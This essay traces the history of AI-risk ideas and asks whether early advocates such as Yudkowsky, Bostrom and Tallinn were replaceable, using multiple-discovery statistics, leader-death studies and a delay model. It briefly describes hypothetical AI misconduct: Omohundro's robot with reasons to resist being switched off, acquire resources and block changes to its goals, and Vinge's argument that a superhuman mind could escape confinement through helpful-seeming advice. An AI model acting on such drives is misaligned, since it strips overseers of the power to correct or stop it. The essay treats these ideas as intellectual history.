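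Researchers asked experts how likely it was, at each point in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that the crisis would end peacefully, as it did, and how likely a more violent ending was. The two answers should add up to 100%, and they came to only slightly more when experts judged all the violent endings together. The researchers also split the violent endings into six kinds, according to where the fighting took place, how many people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The estimates for the six kinds added up to far more than the estimate for violent endings as a whole, and adding the estimate for peace brought the total to well over 100%.

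The likely reason is that people give some probability to each outcome they can picture, and an air strike that kills Soviet soldiers is easier to picture than "a more violent ending". Someone might give violent endings a 20% chance overall and then give each of the six kinds 6%, which adds up to 36%.

Unpacking alternative histories into specific scenarios makes them seem more likely, and so makes what happened seem more contingent. Histories of the early community usually do this already, because they describe particular gifts, meetings and changes of mind, and each suggests a vivid way recognition could have failed. A writer who instead listed everyone else who might have raised the alarm would make recognition seem likely again. Levy notes that scholars deliberately use counterfactual scenarios to partly correct hindsight bias. But these scenarios can overcorrect, and the two errors may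 not cancel out. It helps to unpack both recognition and its failure in equal detail, and to check that the probabilities still add up to 100%.

### The case of *Superintelligence*

The claim "If Bostrom had not written *Superintelligence*, AI researchers would not have discussed AI risk by 2016" is literally false, because Stuart Russell raised the subject at a conference panel in 2013, a year before the book came out. Its defenders must mean something stronger by "discussed". A fairer version is that, without the book, machine-learning researchers would not have produced a widely read technical paper on AI safety and a workshop at a top conference by the end of 2016. Both happened that year, so this version gives a definite outcome to explain.

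The smallest change that would remove Bostrom's book Superintelligence from history is that he decides in 2012 to write journal articles instead. He would still have his institute, his earlier papers and his lectures. If he had never taken an interest in AI, much more would have been different, so imagining that would test a different claim. The smaller change would be more plausible if letters showed that he nearly gave up on the book.

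Imagining history without the book leaves most of the background unchanged, including the rise of deep learning and the earlier warning by Russell, Hawking and Tegmark. It is harder to decide whether Elon Musk's funding would change. Musk praised the book, and in January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. If the book persuaded him to donate, he wouldn't have done so without it, and a critic who argues that the discussion would have happened anyway can't rely on those grants to produce it.

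Musk's money is also the most obvious way the book could have led to the events of 2016. For that to have happened, the book had to worry him more than his conversations and other reading did, the grants had to reach machine-learning researchers, and the research they funded or the respectability they gave the field had to lead to the paper or the workshop. The last step looks weakest. The book had not persuaded most researchers, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had several authors at Google, where they didn't need a grant. But Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and one of the paper's authors worked there, so the book may also have contributed to the paper through OpenAI.

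In the rival story, Russell's reputation and advances in AI lead to the paper and the workshop on nearly the same schedule. The journalist James Barrat had also published a popular book about the same danger, *Our Final Invention*, in 2013. AI researchers seem to have paid it much less attention than *Superintelligence*, which suggests that a substitute would have needed an author of Bostrom's standing.

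Private papers could help to decide between the two stories:

| Record | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and emails behind "Concrete Problems" | The authors took up the subject after reading the book | They were planning such a paper before mid-2014 |
| The proposal for the 2016 workshop | Grants that followed the book paid the organizers | The organizers had worked on safe machine learning for years |
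| Musk's letters from before he read the book | He shows no concern about AI | He is already worried and looking for projects to fund |
| Talks and papers on AI safety, by date | A sharp rise after the book, mostly among its readers | A steady rise that began earlier |
| Other writers' book proposals | Nobody of similar standing was planning one | Somebody was, and stopped when Bostrom's came out |

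Citations of the book would be weaker evidence than any of these, because authors often cite famous books that they didn't need.

On what is publicly known, the stricter claim is probably false too. Without the book, the paper and the workshop, or close equivalents, had perhaps a two-in-three chance of appearing by the end of 2016. The book probably still mattered, by making serious discussion more likely and bringing some of it forward. This estimate can't be applied to a history without the early community, because many of the people who would have made up for the missing book belonged to it or worked closely with it. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was one of the community's main funders and a founder of the Future of Life Institute.

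### Where evidence can come from

For claims of that size, imagined histories become too uncertain, and comparisons with real cases have to carry more of the weight.

If several people worked out the danger without knowing about one another, the idea did not depend on any one of them. Independence is hard to prove, because people forget what they have read, and they all grew up with much the same science fiction. Independent discovery is also evidence mainly about the early stages of recognition.

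Economists have studied what happens to a field when a prominent scientist dies early, which is a rare chance to observe the field without that person. But the scientist's earlier papers and students remain, so these studies don't show what would have happened if the person had never entered the field, which is the the subject of most counterfactuals about AI risk.

Communities that had little contact with the early advocates, because of language, politics or academic discipline, can partly stand in for a world without them. If researchers in such a community became worried as their own systems improved, that would be good evidence that growing capabilities were enough to cause concern. But one translated article or one colleague back from a conference can end the separation, and by the end of 2014 newspapers around the world had carried the argument about AI risk.

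Other dangers, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, also had early advocates and reluctant experts. But they differ from AI in how visible the harm was, who profited from the technology and how easily scientists could measure the threat, and such differences outnumber the dangers available to compare. Historians are also unlikely to include dangers that went unrecognized because no early advocate appeared, so the known cases will make recognition look more dependable than it is.

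## Did different people reach the idea of AI risk independently?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Without Darwin, biologists could still have learned about natural selection from Wallace.

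The same reasoning might show that nobody was essential to the idea of AI risk, since people had been warning about machines for more than a century before 2000. Those warnings are stronger evidence if the people who gave them had not read one another and were all warning about the same thing.

### Apples and blindfolded men

The sociologist Robert Merton, who did most to develop the study of repeated discoveries, examined 264 of them in 1961 and called them multiples. He proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them again. A discovery can also look unique because rivals heard about it and stopped working on the same problem.

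The historian Derek de Solla Price soon offered a less grand explanation. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching up at random into a tree with 1,000 apples. Some apples end up with two or three hands on them and others with none. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent and individually unlikely events coincide, gives the expected numbers. They are close to Merton's:

| People per discovery (or apple) | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
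|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in those of Ogburn and Thomas. In his summary in *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton attributes so much to luck that neither genius nor social conditions alone can explain discovery. In Price's example, the men miss about 37% of the apples. Scientists could likewise make many discoveries two or three times and still miss a large share of what they might have found.

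The model also gives the chance that a discoverer had a replacement. Suppose that n other people each have a small, independent chance p of reaching the idea by some date. The expected number of other discoverers is m = np. The chance that there are none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵐ when p is small, so:

P(at least one other discoverer) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ

The chance that someone else would have reached the idea depends on m, the expected number of such people. It is 39% if m is 0.5, 63% if m is 1, and 95% if m is 3. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of reaching the idea, m would be 3, and removing any one person from history would probably not remove the idea.

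The formula assumes we know m and that people's chances are independent. Merton's numbers suggest that m varies a good deal from one discovery to another. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is m/3, that of quadruplets to triplets is m/4, and so on, so each ratio gives an estimate of m. These estimates would roughly agree if m were the same for every discovery, but the first three are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8. The counts are small, but the increase suggests that many more people were close to some discoveries than to others.

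Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in four collections, including Merton's and a set of 1,434 that Simonton spent a decade assembling. They nevertheless conclude that scientific discoveries are inevitable. That doesn't follow for any particular discovery, because the average can be high even if nobody else was pursuing some of the ideas. If half of all ideas have an m of 6 and the other half have an m of 0, the average is 3, and the formula gives a 95% chance of a replacement when the true figure is about 50%.

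### How often someone else has the idea

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley reports that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies found almost all of them had been invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. Clancy responds to this kind of argument in *How common is independent discovery?* by saying that lists of examples show only that repeated discovery is possible, not how common it is, because the people who compile them go looking for such cases.

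Studies that start from everything produced in a field find much lower rates. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they work out in a shared database, usually before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. More than one team worked on about 2.9% of proteins. Clancy gets a similar figure, about 2.5% per project, from a 1966 survey of academics. If there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes an idea, the chance that nobody else does within 20 years is 54 to 67%.

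Ideas that look important in advance are more likely to be rediscovered. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. This may explain much of the gap between Lemley's surveys and Clancy's estimates, since significant technologies are often ones that many people were trying to build. Brian Potter's study, excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025), gives the example of miners' lamps. Lamps kept causing fires in mines, so many people tried to design a safer one.

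Clancy thinks we are most likely to miss ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people work on them. For most of the 20th century, AI risk was such an idea. Mine fires had given inventors a reason to work on safer lamps, but no computer was close to escaping anyone's control, and working out what would happen if one did would have done little for an AI researcher's career. We should therefore expect that fewer people independently discovered AI risk than invented the telephone, at least for any part of the idea that took serious work.

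### What counts as the same discovery

By describing it loosely, a historian can make almost any discovery look as if several people made it independently. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, a standard example of multiple discovery. Kuhn thought that its supposed discoverers had found various pieces that other scientists soon put together into the theory, rather than all finding the same thing at the same time.

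Automated searches for simultaneous discoveries have a similar problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a hand check of 80 papers. The researchers classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, leaving only 34 that involved independent discoverers.

Hidden contact is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues cite the double helix as an example, since Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published on it in 1953, the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so this is weak evidence that two groups would have found the structure separately. Whitty gives a much better example, the Bernoulli numbers, which are important in number theory. This sequence appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki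 in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, and historians who looked for a connection think the discoveries were independent.

*Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (Measure for Measure, 2024) argues that researchers who share the same background knowledge will naturally arrive at the same results, so independent discoveries can't show that researchers with a different background would have made them too. This objection matters less for AI risk than for physics, because the dispute is about whether Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle were necessary, and they didn't create the shared background of computers, Darwin's ideas and robot stories.

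### From Butler to Joy

In 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* and applied it to machinery. He argued that machines, which people helped to reproduce, were improving far faster than animals ever had, and he expected that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He proposed immediately destroying every machine. Butler was probably at least half joking, and he knew nothing of programmable computers that pursue goals, but he did describe people losing control to something they had built.

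In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities before long, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing therefore knew Butler's novel, so two of the best-known early warnings are not independent. But he added a reason to expect the danger from digital computers, which he understood better than almost anyone. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that people would feel humbled even if they could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

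I. J. Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, and the two talked about machine intelligence. In his 1965 paper, Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a still better machine, which could do the same, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction. The usual list of early warnings includes Butler, Turing and Good, but Turing had read Butler and was friends with Good, so these aren't three independent discoveries.

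Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, has a better claim to independence. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he worried more about machines doing exactly what people had told them to do than about machines rising above people. If we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He drew on a checkers program that had learned to beat its creator, Arthur Samuel, and on tales such as the sorcerer's apprentice, in which magic carries out commands too literally. Wiener had discussed cybernetics with Turing in 1947, so the idea could have passed between them, but Turing's warnings of 1951 don't contain this argument.

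In 1984, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a point much like Wiener's. He warned that it is dangerous to give a machine a goal without understanding how the machine will carry it out, and that the greatest risk would come from goal-seeking programs designed to make themselves more powerful. In a later edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credit him with a story about a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. Minsky and Wiener had been colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several years, so Minsky may well have known Wiener's argument.

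Minsky's warning appeared in an afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. He quoted Good at length. He also argued that people could not confine such a machine for long, because a mind that thought a million times faster than they did would eventually give them helpful advice that also allowed it to escape.

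Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. They raised the possibility of bad outcomes as well as good ones, but came to no firm conclusion. Their question reached nearly everyone who studied AI.

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* and named his sources in it. He had read an advance copy of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which contained a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about dependence on machines. He had also read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Joy worried most about technologies that can copy themselves, and he counted robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines among them. He wanted people to give up some kinds of research altogether.

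Other people also raised the possibility that machines would displace humanity. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with robots having killed almost everyone, and Čapek connected the play with the Jewish legend of the golem. The British engineer Kevin Warwick predicted a takeover by machines in a 1997 book. Moravec also expected machines to replace people, but he looked forward to them as humanity's children, so someone could make the prediction without meaning it as a warning.

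### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro

Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that he decided what to do with his life at sixteen, when he read a passage by Vinge about how the future becomes unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist. At first he wanted to speed up the creation of such minds, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued instead that a machine would have no human motives unless its designers put them there, and that it could cause a disaster by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal. One of his examples was a machine that turns the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

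Nick Bostrom used nearly the same example in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken part in the same online discussions of future technology since the late 1990s, and Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in the 2003 paper that introduced his paperclip example. In 2012 Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence and stated them carefully, in the form most writers now use. He was already writing about superintelligence in the 1990s, so he might have reached much of this alone, but their published work can't be counted as two independent discoveries.

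Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics, approached the problem through economics. His 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" started from the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever action best serves its goals. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would probably help it win, so it has a reason to acquire some. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a robot with a different goal would win fewer games. None of this depends on chess, so designers would need to take special care with almost any goal.

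Omohundro had contact with the early AI risk community, so he may not have arrived at instrumental convergence independently. In his paper, he thanked Yudkowsky for discussing its ideas with him, and he had already presented similar ideas at a conference organized by Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom cited him in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton later made a similar argument about subgoals, but by then the earlier versions had been in print for years.

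### Which parts people found more than once

"The idea of AI risk" is several ideas, and people seem to have found some of them much more often than others. The counts below are judgments, because nobody can prove that two people had no contact.

| Part of the idea | Who stated it | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could surpass people and take control | Butler, Čapek, Turing, Good, Vinge | At least two |
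| A machine that does as it is told could cause a disaster | Wiener, Minsky | One or two |
| High intelligence can go with any goal | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Probably one |
| Most goals give a machine reason to seek power | Minsky, Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom | One or two |

The first row is what we would expect if the idea were easy to reach. Butler got it from Darwin, and Čapek got it from a legend. People in several countries and professions also kept finding it worth repeating. If m for this part was at least 3 over the century before 2000, which seems a cautious assumption, the chance that a world without Butler would still have had the idea by 2000 was at least 95%.

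The case for the last two rows is weaker. David Hume had argued in the 18th century that no one can work out what to want by reason alone, so a philosopher who thought about intelligent machines could have found the orthogonality thesis without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But Yudkowsky at first believed something close to the opposite, even though he had thought about such machines for years. The argument about power was probably easier to reach, because Omohundro needed only textbook economics and Minsky had already told a story that illustrates it.

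An m between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for a detailed written version of both arguments appearing by 2014 without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. That gives a 39 to 63% chance that someone else would have produced one. The estimate is rough, and the true chance may be lower because the possible authors were not independent. Several knew each other, and a lack of interest in AI would have discouraged them all at once. The chance would be higher for a later date, particularly once machines that could converse gave more people a reason to think about what goals such machines might have.

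The list of early warnings is also selective in the way Clancy describes. People who already cared about AI risk searched old books and lectures for these warnings. They had less reason to collect examples of people who came close to the idea without reaching it. One example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name. Minsky and his three co-authors suggested that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but treated this as a research topic and gave no warning.

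### Warnings that few people acted on

Merton noticed that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) lists Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the many who had remarked on it, and traces its ingredients back some 350 years to Francis Bacon. Hardly anyone had built on the idea, and Merton wrote that it seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Much the same was true of AI risk before 2000. Good and Wiener each added something, but nobody turned their few pages into a field of research.

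Merton also argued that a discovery often has to be made more than once before it becomes part of science. Scientists often publish a finding that nobody notices, and it has no effect until someone finds it again. Repeated discoveries are useful because each one gives the idea another chance to be heard. AI risk had many such chances. Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied to him in *Science* the same year, arguing that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own. Good's paper appeared in a series that computer scientists read. The field's leading textbook included the question from 1995, but most AI researchers didn't treat the danger as a real problem for another two decades.

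The idea was therefore easy to state, but stating it did not bring about recognition. The early statements still had some effect. Vinge learned from Good, and Yudkowsky read Vinge in 1996, at sixteen, and founded his institute four years later.

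## Would someone else have done the work of the early advocates?

By 2000 Good, Wiener and Vinge had published their warnings, but hardly anyone worked on AI risk as a job. By the end of 2014 there was a detailed argument, several organizations and a steady supply of recruits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn did much of the work in between. How much their absence would have mattered depends on their replaceability, meaning how likely someone else would have been to do the same work, and how soon.

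### Three different jobs

Yudkowsky worked on AI risk for years without a degree or a university post, and much of his influence came from recruiting. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of blog posts, mostly about how to reason well, hoping they would help people think more clearly about AI. In 2010 he began a Harry Potter fan fiction with a scientifically minded hero, which reached people who would not have read a paper on machine intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, who each later ran his institute, came to it through LessWrong.

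Bostrom made the subject academically respectable. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) credits him less with originality than with applying the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, so academics could now cite a book instead of a website for his argument.

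Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, supplied money and introductions. He came across Yudkowsky's writing around 2009, arranged to meet him and became one of the institute's main donors. He then helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Apart from Peter Thiel, almost none of the many rich technologists in 2009 were paying for work on AI risk.

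Chance affected how these people met. In 1996, as a graduate student in London, Bostrom learned of an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organization for people who hoped that technology would transform humanity. Yudkowsky belonged to the same group. In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price and said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price was about to move to Cambridge, where he and Tallinn founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees. Chance also partly determined the subject of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had been writing a book about threats to human survival in general, and the chapter on AI grew until he moved it into its own file.

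A chance meeting can lead to something that was likely to happen anyway. In the 1990s, arguments about superhuman machines were welcome in few places on the internet, so two people who wanted to have them were quite likely to end up in the same one. Price and Tallinn's meeting in a taxi is a better example of luck, because Price had no reason to go looking for Tallinn.

Location mattered too. Bostrom's institute shared offices in Oxford with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the philosopher Toby Ord worked with both. Many early effective altruists cared mainly about global poverty. If Bostrom had set up his institute in another city, the movement might have taken much longer to send people and money toward work on AI risk.

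### Long years without company

Bostrom told Khatchadourian in 2015 that there had been "all these long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all". He was one of the few who did, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the record mostly supports him. When Yudkowsky's institute turned to technical research in 2013, it had only a handful of researchers.

Researchers had good reasons to avoid the subject of AI risk. Bostrom thought academics stayed away because they didn't want colleagues to confuse them with cranks and popular futurists. Decades of disappointment had made AI researchers cautious. They had divided their field into narrow problems such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if the whole project succeeded came to seem distant, even silly.

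AI researchers briefly considered the danger in 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the field's main professional association, gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. But most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, and some worried about raising a false alarm. Bart Selman, who helped organize the panel, recalled the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". So some of the people best placed to take over the founders' work had considered the problem and put it aside.

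AI researchers might not have considered AI risk at all without the early advocates. Horvitz had been a friend of Good's, so he could have learned of the idea without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But he told Khatchadourian that people outside the field were studying Good's paper like a Bible, and that this was part of why he thought AI researchers should look into it. Many of those outsiders belonged to the transhumanist movement, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom also came from.

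Oren Etzioni, for example, had the idea and dropped it. He explored such questions in a brief paper and concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. By 2015, decades after the paper, he was running the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and calling the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". In the mid-1990s he would have looked like a better candidate to found a field of AI safety than Yudkowsky, who was then a teenager.

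### Who else was available

People who think the founders were replaceable point out how much had already reached the public. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion in 1997. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were publishing estimates of when computers would match the human brain, philosophy students were reading about thinking machines in their first year, and films about robot takeovers were common. Anyone likely to work in AI could come across these ideas without reading Yudkowsky. On this view, he sped up recognition of the risk by connecting donors with researchers and readers with ideas, but many other people were looking for similar connections and would have made them a little later or a little less well.

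Bostrom thinks that if history started again, the industrial revolution might happen at another time or place, but people would eventually make all the same important inventions, given something like a hundred thousand years. The same may be true of arguments about AI over that timescale.

Many of the people who had absorbed these ideas, like Moravec and the young Yudkowsky, were enthusiasts, so not everyone who knew the ideas should be counted as a possible replacement. Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with machines. A replacement had to expect superhuman machines, worry about them, and give up a better career to do something about it.

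Several people were at least worried. In a 2003 book, Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, though AI was far from his main concern. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis, but by then he had been debating the subject online with Yudkowsky's circle for years. The most telling case may be Bill Joy, whose 2000 article reached far more readers than anything Yudkowsky was writing. Joy had money, fame and a technical reputation, but he founded no institute, and in 2005 he joined a venture capital firm.

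### How independent was Stuart Russell?

Stuart Russell is the best candidate for a replacement, because he had the standing in AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom lacked. In August 2013 he raised the danger on a panel at one of the field's main international conferences, in Beijing. In November he gave a talk about it at an art gallery in south London. *Superintelligence* came out the following summer, so it can't have prompted him to speak.

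Russell's interest was also much older, and neither it nor his related technical work depended on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. According to an August 2026 article in Air Mail, he had called AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, but few people listened until ChatGPT arrived. His textbook supports the early date. In 1995 it included the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, and the 2003 edition listed the end of the human race among the possible consequences. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published methods for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. He later drew on this work when he proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them.

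But Russell had encountered the early community's arguments before he began to campaign. The 2009 edition of his textbook cites Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Yudkowsky's chapter in the collection Bostrom edited. Russell's co-author, Peter Norvig, had spoken at the 2007 conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Russell quickly became an ally of the community once he was speaking publicly. One of his co-authors on the April 2014 warning was Max Tegmark, who was then setting up the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others.

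Russell had therefore been asking the question for eighteen years before he made it a public cause. In that time the early community had worked out detailed arguments, and deep learning had started to succeed. Either could have prompted him to speak out. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian that other researchers were reconsidering because nearly all of them had seen progress they didn't expect. He also liked to tell them how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is an argument for taking AI seriously early, and it comes from the history of physics rather than from the early community.

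It seems more likely than not that Russell would have spoken out by the end of 2016 without the early community, provided that AI had improved on the same schedule. His advocacy would have replaced much of what *Superintelligence* did for the subject's reputation, but not the earlier work, because he would have started at least thirteen years after Yudkowsky.

### What happens when a prominent person dies

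Economists can use unexpected deaths to measure how much individuals matter, because the timing of such a death usually has little to do with how the person's work was going.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The drop was larger for those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's, but no larger for those who had lost a well-connected co-author. Output probably fell because they had lost a source of ideas, and not just a patron.

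Comparing whole subfields gives a different result. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, papers by the scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to similar subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years the extra papers fully made up for the missing ones. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and other scientists cited these papers unusually often.

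This is good evidence that established fields can replace their leaders. But the outsiders entered subfields that already had journals, grants and agreed questions, and AI risk in 2000 had none of these. The outsiders also didn't publish more in total, so their new papers took the place of work they would have done elsewhere.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders hesitate to challenge a star who dominates a field. The founders of the AI risk field may have kept people away for a different reason, because transhumanists made the subject look disreputable. Respectable academics might have taken it up sooner without them, though academics had not done so in the decades before Yudkowsky's institute existed. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that gatekeeping could be useful when a field is new, because people can build on shared assumptions and methods.

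National leaders provide a different comparison. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) examined 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. Growth always varies, but the variance of these changes was 31% higher than they would expect if leaders made no difference. They estimated that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they found no effect in democracies. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterward.

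Jones and Olken concluded that national leaders matter where institutions are weak. AI risk had almost no institutions in 2000, so by this reasoning its first leaders should have mattered a good deal, although Yudkowsky, unlike a dictator, could only persuade people. But economic growth was as likely to rise as to fall after a leader's death, and the average change was close to zero. The founders of AI risk could likewise have made a large difference without being better than whoever would have taken their place.

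Later studies make credit even harder to assign. In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler also found that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies, but they found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated each national leader's contribution to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Economists usually can't tell which leaders helped their economies, even with decades of growth data, so confident claims about the influence of one blogger or philosopher deserve some suspicion.

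Young companies may be the closest parallel. Becker and Hvide, in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied what happened to startups after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. Larger startups lost about 60% of their sales on average, and small ones were less likely to survive. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found that a startup also ends up much smaller if it loses someone who joined in its first year. Yudkowsky's institute would probably have closed if he had died in 2002. But when a bakery closes, its customers often find another, and these studies don't follow the customers. For AI risk, we want to know how long it would have taken someone else to take up the same work.

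### An illustrative model of the delay

A simple model can at least identify which assumptions matter most. Suppose that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tallinn all disappear from history at the end of 2000, while AI improves as it actually did. A substitute then turns up at random. The substitute is anyone who starts the same work, whether a person or a group. Let *a* be the rate at which substitutes appear each year until the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and let *b* be the rate from then on. The first period lasts 22 years, so:

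P(substitute before 2023) = 1 − e⁻²²ᵃ

Expected delay = (1 − e⁻²²ᵃ)/a + e⁻²²ᵃ/b

In the second formula, the first term is the average time spent waiting before 2023. The second term is the chance that the wait continues past that point, multiplied by the average further wait if it does.

Nobody has measured these rates. As a starting point, let *a* be 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance each year, and let *b* be 1, because ChatGPT gave far more people a reason to start. The chance of a substitute before 2023 is then about 67%, and the expected delay is about 13.7 years. Other rates give different answers:

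| Yearly rate before 2023 (*a*) | Yearly rate afterward (*b*) | Chance of a substitute before 2023 | Expected delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 20% | 20.6 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 36% | 18.4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 67% | 13.7 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 89% | 9.0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 99% | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 67% | 15.0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 67% | 13.4 |

The delay depends mostly on the rate before ChatGPT. Raising that rate from 0.01 to 0.20 cuts the delay from more than 20 years to 5. Raising the later rate 25-fold, from 0.2 to 5, shortens the delay by only 1.6 years, because most of the waiting has already happened by the time ChatGPT is released. Two people who agree about how the public would react to chatbots could therefore still disagree by fifteen years about how long the delay would have been without the founders.

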